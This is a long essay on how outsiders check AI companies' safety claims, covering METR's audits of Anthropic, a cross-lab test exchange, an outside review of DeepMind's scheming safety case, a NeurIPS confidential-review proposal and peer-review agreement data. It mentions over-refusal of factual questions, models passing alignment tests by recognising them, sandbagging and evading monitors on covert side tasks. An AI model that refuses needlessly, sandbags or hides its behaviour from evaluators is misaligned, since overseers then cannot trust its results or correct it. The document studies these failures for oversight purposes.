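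The table compares what each kind of checker can usually see of a closed model. The auditor's column describes AAL-2 as proposed, and few real engagements have come close to it.

| Material | Journal or conference reviewer | Auditor at AAL-2 | Government tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's safety argument | The manuscript and supplement | The full internal version | The public version, and internal documents in some trials |
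| The model | The public service, if it is already out | Several versions, with grey-box access | A version before release, usually with black-box access |
| The model without safeguards | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| The model's written reasoning | Examples the authors choose | Yes | In some trials |
| Records of the company's tests | Only if the authors supply them | A sample | Seldom |
| Training data | Seldom | Part of it | Seldom |
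| Staff and records of decisions | No | Yes | Seldom |

An open-weight model changes the first two columns, since a reviewer with enough computing power can run it, remove the safeguards and examine its internals. The last three rows would stay much the same, and they are where an auditor would look for the two worrying tests that the company left out of its paper.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

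METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. For the first review, METR (2025) saw unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft of an internal critique, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but had two major objections to the evidence.

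METR had two concerns about the report on Opus 4.6. The first was that the model might have behaved well in alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. The second was that the evidence that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough to do serious damage on its own came mainly from a small survey of Anthropic's employees. METR did not think the survey would reliably detect a dangerous new ability. METR was left uncertain about one of the report's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

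METR also learned of a problem with a published number by asking Anthropic privately. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. In correspondence, Anthropic told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors. A journal reviewer could have asked the same question, but a company may be less frank when it expects its answer to be published, as *Nature* did with DeepSeek's replies to its reviewers.

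The public version left out five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought publishing them would have some downside for Anthropic and add little to the public's understanding of the risk, although some of the information in one passage could have been released with little downside.

In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of another Anthropic report, on the risk that its models could automate research and development. METR found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that this risk was very low. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, and had counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR still accepted the conclusion, but on other grounds, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

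These two reviews only modestly support the argument for access. METR said that the redacted passages had little influence on its view of the sabotage report. It also said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A careful outsider could have made many of the same objections from the public text and been reassured by the same lack of incidents, though nobody deciding before release would have that evidence.

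### The November 2026 assessment

Access mattered far more later in the year. From August to October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

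The same project let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence wasn't false, but it sounded more certain than the private version, and a reviewer with only the public text couldn't have known that.

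The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much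 is missing, but they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement, since METR has less reason to play down a danger, but it is a much weaker check than letting other experts examine the evidence.

These reviews were not especially fast either. METR's assessment of the July models came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date the risk report covered, compared with twenty weeks from deadline to decision at NeurIPS. METR tests some models before release, and an auditor already inside a company should be able to work faster. But an audit that starts only when the company finishes its report can arrive nearly as late as a conference review.

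### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

Rival developers can also check each other's models. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from safety tests each had run on the other's public models, with some of the usual filters relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than Anthropic's own models did, while o3 generally behaved as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of questions in some tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often but gave more wrong answers.

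A rival has the skill and computing power for such tests and doesn't need a fee. It also brings tests the developer did not design, which help show whether a good result holds up under a different method. But neither company examined the other's internal records, and both had already released the models. Competitors that expect to test each other again may also be lenient, and they are unlikely to share the training secrets that an AAL-2 auditor would want to see.

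### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The most serious objection to auditing is that the company usually chooses the auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed despite professional audits, as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. Yet their scheme would require someone other than the company to pay the auditor only at AAL-3 and above. At lower levels, they would rely on disclosure of financial ties, limits on an auditor's income from any one client, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors.

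METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, though it did accept free use of the company's models. It can afford to turn down fees because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it still depends on Anthropic for access, and a harsh reviewer might not be invited back. METR's published criticisms suggest that this has not silenced it, but they aren't evidence of how an auditor with less funding would act. Anthropic's own Long-Term Benefit Trust could also commission a review. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that it had not done so for the August report.

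Confidentiality terms can be a more direct form of control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or stopped METR from publishing it. The company did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers won't learn of reviews that a company vetoes, so the published ones may be more favorable to the company. A right to disclose redactions, like the one METR had in November, is better because it lets readers see some of the company's interference.

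Few people can do this work. METR's November project took roughly 27 person-weeks to answer one question about one company. METR has also reviewed or tested models at OpenAI, Google and Meta, so a blind spot shared by its staff could affect safety claims across the industry. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators, which should help if they have comparable expertise. Brundage and colleagues propose formal accreditation for auditors and a body to audit the auditors. Both would take time to set up, and in the meantime journals would draw on many of the same experts.

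Finally, every auditor is another place secrets can leak from. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case, but companies can cite such incidents when they refuse deeper access.

### What the law requires

Most current laws require companies to describe their safety measures, but few require anyone else to check them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million for breaking it. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, under which they send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models, but doesn't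 specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access could be enough for a minor update.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This answers the objection that a company can refuse an audit, at least for developers the law covers. The law does not by itself ensure that enough qualified auditors will be ready in little more than a year.

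A legal duty to audit is also only as useful as the standard auditors apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Many frameworks say that the company "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate". No auditor could establish that a company had broken such a promise. Stricter commitments are possible, since a company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve would score 54%.

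### Criticism after publication

Outside critics avoid several of the problems with auditors. The company does not choose them, pay them or approve what they write, and anyone with a good argument can join in. They can also return to a claim years later, when new methods have made it easier to test.

Researchers have had little reason to do this work, because conferences mainly reward new results. In a 2025 position paper, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that machine-learning conferences create a "refutations and critiques" track. They argued that conferences inevitably accept some misleading or wrong papers and have no official process for correcting them. Reviewers would assess the critiques as they do other papers, and successful critics would get a prestigious publication. The position paper includes a sample critique of a paper that a major conference had selected for a talk.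 The track would do little for most safety claims unless it also accepted critiques of system cards, which never go through a conference.

A critic can sometimes overturn a claim with public material alone. In 2024, Meta published a test of hacking ability and concluded from language models' poor results that they were not yet proficient. Google's security team Project Zero then gave models tools such as a debugger and more room to reason, and the top score on one group of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Meta had reported its results correctly but greatly underestimated what the models could do. Project Zero could show this because Meta had released the test and the models were available to outsiders.

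More often, critics can find a discrepancy but not explain it. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that the model scored 24% on part of RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, and that its predecessor scored 21%. METR had earlier got the predecessor to score 51%. If Anthropic had failed to elicit its models' full abilities, its test was poor evidence that the new model lacked dangerous research skills. Anthropic said that technical differences made the two sets of scores not directly comparable. Outsiders couldn't tell whether those differences explained the gap, but an auditor could have rerun Anthropic's test with METR's setup.

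### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a structured critique can achieve without inside access. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They worked from public documents, except that DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft.

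DeepMind's argument has two steps. First, to cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, a basic grasp of its own circumstances. Second, tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both. If both steps are right, the model cannot cause such harm.

The reviewers used real accidents to challenge the first step of DeepMind's argument. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. But in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had tried to hide anything. If one bad change can get past ordinary checks, a hostile model might need only the right access and one opportunity to do severe harm.

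This is a strong objection, though their second example is weaker. A software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, less than half the $1 billion that Barrett and colleagues set as the financial threshold for severe harm. They had to set one because DeepMind had not defined the term.

On the second step, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. The tests covered a narrow range of situations, and DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Both points raise doubts about whether the tests measure the danger, and the reviewers could make them without running the model.

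They had more trouble with questions about DeepMind. They could not tell whether the argument covered use by one laboratory or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or which tools and safeguards came with the model. They also did not know whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research. They judged the safety case by the standards for a release decision, so some of their criticisms may be unfair if it was only research. An auditor could have settled this by asking the people who made the release decision.

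The critique appeared in April 2026, ten months after the model card it examined, so it did not influence the original release. Barrett and colleagues could write it only because DeepMind had explained its reasoning in detail and released its tests. They worried that criticism like theirs might discourage developers from publishing safety cases, since a company that publishes only its conclusion gives critics much less to criticize.

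## The case for confidential review of withheld evidence

Barrett and colleagues could examine DeepMind's argument because DeepMind chose to publish it, and METR saw more at Anthropic because Anthropic gave it access. Vishwarupe and colleagues want a rule that depends less on a company's goodwill. Under their proposal, authors who make a safety claim in a NeurIPS paper would have to show someone the evidence. If it were too dangerous to publish, a small panel of experts would inspect it in confidence. If the authors could not allow that either, they would have to weaken the claim to fit the evidence that others could check. Readers would then know how much of the evidence outsiders had seen, though NeurIPS would not certify any model as safe.

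One reason to choose NeurIPS is that other conferences tend to copy it. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) both followed NeurIPS after it introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019 and required an ethics statement in 2020.

### Listing each claim and its limits

NeurIPS would add five questions to the checklist that authors already complete. The first asks whether the paper makes a safety claim about a frontier model, and most authors could answer no within minutes. The others would fill in a claim inventory, which lists every safety claim in the paper with its scope, the material needed to check it and any known uncertainty. They would also have to give a margin of error for every number. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect this to take several hours for some papers.

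The scope statement covers four things:

- which version of the model the authors tested
- whether they tested it offline or in live use
- which other components, such as filters or human monitors, were running
- what could make the result misleading, such as errors by the model that scored the answers

In a scope statement, DeepSeek would have had to say that its praise for how R1 handles requests about crime applied only to the service with the filter on.

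The inventory needs no confidential access or new staff, so NeurIPS could adopt it alone. But it has an important gap: authors list the claims they make, not the tests they ran. A company that ran ten tests and reported only the eight reassuring ones could complete the inventory truthfully.

### Three tiers of disclosure

Authors would assign each claim to one of three tiers.

| Tier | When it applies | Who sees the evidence | What the authors may conclude |
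|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no serious risk | Everyone gets the prompts, code, scoring guide and model version | Whatever the evidence supports |
| Controlled | Publication would be risky, but confidential review is possible | A confidential panel or approved auditors; the public gets a summary and the reasons for secrecy | A strong conclusion with stated qualifications |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | Nobody outside; the public gets the reasons | Background only, and never that a model is below a threshold or ready for release |

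The last row matters most because it gives authors a reason to choose the most open tier they can tolerate. A company that withholds its evidence today can still write "below the threshold" in a system card. NeurIPS would not let it make that claim, and a paper whose main result depended on restricted evidence would not qualify as an empirical safety paper.

Reviewers would check whether the chosen tier was justified, and the panel could rule that material withheld as sensitive was safe to publish. If authors refused to move a claim to a more open tier, the area chair would treat the claim as weaker in the summary, and the paper would carry a "Restricted Claim" label. NeurIPS could reject a paper if its authors had requested confidential review in bad faith.

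### The confidential panel

The panel would have five to seven members serving three-year terms. They could be academics with no funding from a frontier developer in the past two years, staff of government AI safety institutes, or researchers from evaluators such as METR, provided that no single developer supplied most of the evaluator's funding. Members would recuse themselves if they had co-written a paper with the authors in the past five years or had a financial or family tie to the company.

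Panel members would read the evidence on a host organisation's secure systems. The host, such as a government institute, would log their access and forbid copies. NeurIPS would choose a host with expertise in the subject, so a claim about biological weapons might go to one institute and a claim about hacking to another. For secret but harmless material, such as a large set of ordinary test prompts, a single qualified expert could replace the panel. Each review would end in a public statement of 200 to 500 words. Ordinary reviewers would judge the rest of the paper.

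A pilot would review at most five papers a year. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that it would need 200 to 300 hours of members' time, or about six to twelve hours per member per paper. That is enough to study a test protocol and check a sample of scores. METR's November project at Anthropic took over three times as many hours as the whole pilot would, but it addressed a much broader question than whether one claim in one paper holds up.

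The plan to hide authors' names from the panel looks unworkable. Members with access to an unreleased frontier model could probably guess whose it was, and they could not recuse themselves over a conflict of interest unless someone told them who had submitted the paper or checked for conflicts on their behalf.

### An invented paper with three claims

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a made-up paper about a model called Frontier-7B. According to its title, training the model to refuse harmful requests reduces its uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons below a critical threshold. The inventory contains one claim in each tier.

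| Claim | Tier | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| On 2,400 secret prompts, the model stayed below the threshold for "medium uplift" | Controlled | The claim stands, but only for offline tests in which the model had no agent tools |
| Training raised refusals on a public set of weapons prompts from 71% to 94% | Public | The claim stands in full, because anyone can rerun the test |
| Ninety days of monitoring suggested no escalation of incidents | Restricted | The sentence stays as background and cannot support a decision to release |

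The imaginary panel receives the secret prompts, the scores, the reasons for the threshold and access to the model. It finds the claim about uplift "adequately supported within the stated scope" but adds three caveats. The scores given by the grading model differed from those of most human judges on about 8% of a sample of 200 prompts, and the authors had not worked out how this affected the result. They also had not tried the tested model with agent tools or checked whether it recognised that it was being tested. The review therefore adds information that a reader of an ordinary system card might not get.

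However, the panel also leaves a lot unchallenged. If the 8% disagreement held for the whole test, it would affect 192 of the 2,400 answers. That could be harmless or decisive, depending on how close the model came to the threshold and whether the scoring model tended to miss dangerous answers. The public summary covers neither. The authors say in their scope statement that they did not estimate the scoring model's error rate, while the panel says that they acknowledged it.

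A bigger problem is that none of the three claims supports the title, and the panel doesn't mention this in its caveats. The authors ran the uplift test with the model's refusals relaxed and its other safeguards off, so a low score would suggest that the model lacked the knowledge to be dangerous, but would not show that refusal training had helped. The model does refuse more often in the public test, but that doesn't necessarily mean it gives less uplift, especially if a jailbreak bypasses the refusals.

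The example shows that "adequately supported" needs a definition and that someone has to compare a paper's title and abstract with its inventory. Because it is invented, it can't show how well real panels would perform.

### How economists check data they cannot publish

Economics journals have checked results on confidential data for years. In 2018 the American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes several of the field's leading journals, appointed Lars Vilhuber of Cornell University its first Data Editor. Vilhuber's team reruns authors' code before publication to check that it produces the numbers in the paper. The team handles about 400 articles a year and has written 4,470 reports on 2,791 manuscripts, according to the AEA Data Editor. Undergraduates do almost all the checks after about 20 hours of training.

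Authors with confidential data do not have to publish it, but they must explain how another researcher could get access. The team that checks their manuscripts then usually tries to get access itself. Vilhuber (2023), in *Reproducibility and Transparency versus Privacy and Confidentiality*, reports that the team signed nondisclosure or data-use agreements for 48 manuscripts in 2021, when it checked roughly 415. For one paper that used eBay's transaction records, the authors arranged the contact, but the team then had unrestricted access that did not depend on them.

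Access can still fail for mundane reasons. Vilhuber had permission to examine Swedish prison records on a remote server but had to be in Europe to do it, and a wave of COVID-19 prevented the trip. For a paper on French customs records, the checkers obtained a slightly different extract from the one the author had used, so they tested whether the findings held up on different data. An appendix to the paper reports the result.

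The hardest cases involve a company that will not let authors name it. The AEA Data Editor's *What to do when you have private, even anonymous data* (2026) reports five such cases in the past twelve months and notes that a fraudster would make the same request. Authors must reveal the name in confidence. The Data Editor then contacts the company directly, independently confirms the representative's identity, and asks whether the authors had access to the data and why the name must stay secret. The paper's editor decides whether to go ahead, and a footnote discloses the check to readers. The Data Editor admits that people could probably game this process.

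If the team can't get access, it may ask someone who already has access to do the check. The American Economic Association's *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications* bars anyone who worked on the project from being the checker, and forbids the checker to take code or instructions directly from the authors. The checker must work only from the written instructions, which also shows whether those instructions are complete.

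Evidence from another journal suggests that access makes a large difference. For *Reproducibility in Management Science*, Fišar, Greiner and colleagues (2023) recruited more than 700 reviewers to rerun the analyses in nearly 500 articles. Among articles covered by the journal's 2019 disclosure policy, the reviewers fully or largely reproduced over 95% when they had the necessary data, software and hardware. But they could not get some or all of the data for 29% of articles, and they reproduced 68% overall. Confidential access might close much of that gap, though nobody knows whether the articles with inaccessible data are as sound as the others.

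### A certifier for secret data

The French service cascad does similar work for many journals. Christophe Pérignon and Christophe Hurlin founded it in 2019 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its staff rebuild the authors' computing environment, run the code, and compare every number and curve with those in the paper. They send a report to the journal's editor, who makes the final decision. In *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility*, Pérignon counts about 80 such checks for the journals of the AEA and Britain's Royal Economic Society.

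For confidential French government data, cascad works with CASD, the national centre that gives researchers secure access to such records. CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* explains that an accredited cascad employee gets a virtual machine containing the data and the author's code, and loses access when the check ends. The process takes up to four weeks and costs €500, plus €2,000 for the secure environment after a project's first certification. CASD reports more than 30 certifications since the pilot, so the method works, but on a small scale.

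A shared service saves journals a lot of duplicated effort. Pérignon cites 134 articles based on CASD data in 91 journals, and each journal would otherwise have needed its own accreditation. He also cites an estimate that one team working for 12 leading economics journals could cut the average cost of a check from $763 to $330. Pérignon cofounded cascad, so he has an interest in the idea, but the same logic supports sharing a few secure hosts among NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

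These checks find many problems. When cascad reran the code of 168 research teams that had analysed the same 720 million financial transactions, it reproduced their results exactly only 52% of the time. Small differences count as failures on this measure, so a failure does not mean that a team's conclusions were wrong. But the finding suggests that an honest AI company might also fail to reproduce some of its own safety scores.

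### Artifact badges in computer science

Vishwarupe and colleagues model their labels on the badges of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. Conferences award these badges for a paper's artifacts, which are its code, data and other supporting material. According to sysartifacts' *Badges*, "Available" means the authors have put the material in a public archive, and "Functional" means it is complete, documented and runs. "Results Reproduced" means another team has obtained the main results using the authors' material.

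A guide from cTuning (2020) lets evaluators use the authors' machine remotely in exceptional cases, when the software or hardware is rare or proprietary. A panel reviewing a closed model would need a similar arrangement, but its members would have to trust the company to connect them to the right version.

The badges have a less encouraging record than the economists. Authors usually volunteer for evaluation after acceptance, so a bad result seldom affects publication. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) found badges on only 63 papers, or 9.8% of its sample. Evaluation also takes many people. According to *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026), each evaluator typically handles one to three artifacts, and the EuroSys conference needed 98 evaluators in 2025. Evaluators also rely heavily on personal judgement, because the criteria define each badge but not how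 to test for it.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) cites a survey by Olszewski and colleagues of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at four leading security conferences. Only 40% of the papers came with artifacts, and 44% of those artifacts ran. Setting up evaluation committees made no statistically significant difference to either rate.

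Keita and Homan also point out that code can run perfectly without having produced the numbers in the paper. They propose that independent software record each experiment as it happens, including failed and abandoned runs, and sign the record with a key the authors do not hold. The software would never read the dataset. A panel could use the record to look for the two worrying tests that a company left out, although the company could still run those tests on a machine without the software. The record also would not show whether a test measures the right danger.

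### Would companies stop submitting?

Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections, two of which concern companies' motives. One is that companies don't need NeurIPS's approval to influence governments, and the other is that stricter rules would drive them to publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies send their most important technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that corporate reports lack. They also argue that companies already share private evidence with outsiders, so the new rule would mostly standardize existing practice. They add that readers learn something about a claim if the company can't meet even the controlled tier.

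This reply is only partly convincing. DeepSeek's submission to *Nature* shows that some companies value the prestige, but a company can meet its legal duties in California, Illinois and the European Union without a conference paper. A refusal is also informative only if readers can see it, and a company that never submits its safety claims to NeurIPS leaves no refusal on record.

The precedent from economics is only partly reassuring. Most authors at AEA journals are academics whose careers depend on publication, and the company that owns the data is often a third party with little at stake. An AI company making a safety claim usually writes the paper, owns the evidence and sells the product, and it can sell the product without publishing.

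Company researchers still seem unlikely to withdraw from NeurIPS in large numbers, because they want to publish and most of their papers make no safety claim. They would more likely remove the claims that triggered the rule, for example by describing a new training method in the paper and leaving all the tests for dangerous abilities to the system card. NeurIPS papers would become more trustworthy, but the strongest claims about safety would stay in documents that no panel reviews.

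### Are there enough independent experts?

Another objection is that companies might capture the panel or that its members might leak secrets. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that the pool of qualified experts is small and overlaps with the laboratories they would check. Their rules on funding, terms, conflicts of interest and access logs are meant to address these risks. The rules should reduce bias, but each one also shrinks the pool.

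A panel of seven would have to cover biology, chemistry, hacking, deception and general measurement. That leaves one or two people for most subjects, so a single conflict of interest could remove the only expert on a claim. Industry researchers could then advise without a vote, which is a sensible fallback but would give influence to the people the conflict-of-interest rules were meant to keep out.

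A panel of seven could probably handle five papers a year. But if even one in a thousand NeurIPS submissions needed the full panel, that would be about 22 papers at 2025 levels. Vishwarupe and colleagues would then keep the panel for the most consequential claims and send the rest to single members or partner organisations. Those partners include METR and the government institutes, whose staff are also in demand for audits and tests before release.

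Economists conserve scarce expertise by dividing the work. Undergraduates can rerun code because they only have to check whether the numbers match, not judge the study's quality. Trained staff at a secure host could do the same for a safety test, leaving the panel to decide whether the test measures the danger and whether the threshold makes sense. Even with this division of work, checking needs steady funding. The AEA Data Editor expects budget cuts, and *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) reports that the former data editor of *Management Science* called the current system unlikely to last. That journal now charges $79 per submission to help pay for checks.

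### Secret tests and changing conditions

Critics might also object that the most important tests are too dangerous to share. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that confidential review does not require publication, and the eBay case supports them. But they also say that some evidence, such as live tests of weapons uplift, may be too sensitive even for the panel. For such tests, the scheme would keep unsupported claims out of the proceedings but would not establish whether they were true.

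Critics might also say that a model can behave differently in real use than in a test, so reproducing the test proves little. The scope statement should make this uncertainty visible to people who read it, but many will see only the label "Confidentially Reviewed".

### Progress towards adoption

Vishwarupe and colleagues published the proposal in May 2026, the month that year's NeurIPS papers were due. It would start with the inventory, add the panel in the second year, and add labels and penalties in the third. Even if NeurIPS introduced the inventory for its 2027 conference, the panel would not see its first paper until 2028. Conferences also have little to build on, since Keita and Homan found no major computer science conference with a tamper-evident way to tie a paper's numbers to an actual run.

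## How far reviewers agree with one another

Journals, conferences and confidential panels each rely on a few experts, and their verdicts mean less if different experts would have decided the opposite. NeurIPS tested how often this happens in 2014 and 2021 by giving some papers to two independent committees.

### The NeurIPS experiments

As programme chairs in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence ran an experiment that they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two groups review each one. They assigned reviewers to the groups at random but divided the area chairs by hand, so that each group had the expertise it needed. In all, 166 papers completed the process.

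Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report a larger version of the experiment from 2021, with 882 papers. The chairs assigned each paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split them at random between two copies of the paper. The reviewers did not know that a second copy existed, but the authors did and had to answer each set of reviews separately. In both years a paper got in if either committee accepted it, though in 2021 the chairs could reject it if the other committee had found a fatal flaw.

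| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The two 2021 committees accepted papers 401 times in total, and in 203 of those cases the other committee did not accept the same paper. About half of the accepted papers would therefore have been different if NeurIPS had rerun the process with other reviewers. The 2014 result was nearly the same. Annual submissions grew more than fivefold between 2014 and 2021, but there is no sign that this growth made decisions more arbitrary.

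A disagreement rate of 23.0% is hard to interpret on its own because NeurIPS rejects most papers, so two committees choosing at random would often reject the same ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree.

The 2021 committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. If each had accepted papers at random at that rate, they would have been expected to disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of them. They actually disagreed on 23.0%. Kappa is one minus the ratio of actual to expected disagreement, so it was 1 − 23.0/35.1, or about 0.34, which puts the committees about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

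That figure could be slightly too high or too low. The 882 papers include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews, which count as agreement even though neither committee made a decision. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, leaves them out and gets a disagreement rate of 26.6%, which lowers kappa to about 0.31. But for 50 papers, authors replied only to the reviewers who had given higher scores, which may have driven the two committees further apart.

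Many of the disagreements were mild. Area chairs were able to mark decisions that could easily go the other way, and counting disagreements over those decisions as agreement lowers the disagreement rate to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

### Ethics flags

The 2021 reviewers also had to say whether a paper needed a separate ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

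The same calculation gives a much lower kappa, about 0.11. The committees disagreed on 39 of the 882 papers, or 4.42%. If they had flagged papers at random at the same rates, they would have disagreed on 4.97%, so kappa is 1 − 4.42/4.97. The committees agreed on the other 95.6% of papers, but almost all of these were papers that neither had flagged.

This figure is more relevant to safety than the one for acceptance. Acceptance depends heavily on how new and interesting a paper is, which reasonable people disagree about. To flag a paper, a reviewer has to notice that it might cause harm and pass it to someone better qualified to judge. Review of a safety claim would often start the same way, since a specialist can't examine a problem that nobody has pointed out. If one committee's flag is a sign that a paper deserved a closer look, the other committee missed nearly nine out of ten such papers.

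Mistakes of this kind are also harder to correct. Researchers can submit a good paper elsewhere if NeurIPS rejects it, and more than a third of the papers rejected in 2014 later appeared in other high-quality venues. If reviewers miss a danger and accept the paper, nobody has a similar reason to resubmit it.

Still, 0.11 is a rough figure because it rests on so few papers. Kappa would have been about 0.02 if the lists had shared one paper instead of three, and about 0.25 if they had shared six. The flags also covered much more than dangerous abilities, including privacy, discrimination and copyright.

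Poor instructions probably explain some of the disagreement. After the following year's ethics review, NeurIPS (2022) reported that reviewers wanted more information about what the flag was for and how to use it. The form let them choose a category but not explain their concern. Clearer instructions might raise agreement considerably, and a rule about safety claims would need them even more, because "adequately safeguarded" is vaguer than a breach of privacy. Flags have remained rare, at 3.77% of submissions in 2023 according to NeurIPS, so overall agreement will look high even if reviewers notice different problems.

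### Agreement at journals and in newer data

Journal reviewers agree even less. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined the results of 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average kappa of 0.17, with a margin of error from 0.13 to 0.21. This is lower than the NeurIPS figure partly because most of these studies compared individual reviewers. The NeurIPS figure compares committees, which combine several opinions, so some of the reviewers' differences cancel out.

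Even the kappa of 0.17 may overstate agreement. Among studies that reported correlations instead of kappa, those with more manuscripts found less agreement. Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies tended to get published only if they found high agreement. They found no significant difference in agreement between disciplines, or between journals that hid authors' names and those that did not. The lack of a significant difference between disciplines is weak evidence against expecting reviewers of technical work to agree more because their subject is more exact.

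The newest data, mostly from machine-learning conferences, show little improvement:

- Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, measured agreement on papers from 2021 to 2025 with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle ordered scores and any number of reviewers. It was 0.34 at ICLR and 0.24 at NeurIPS.
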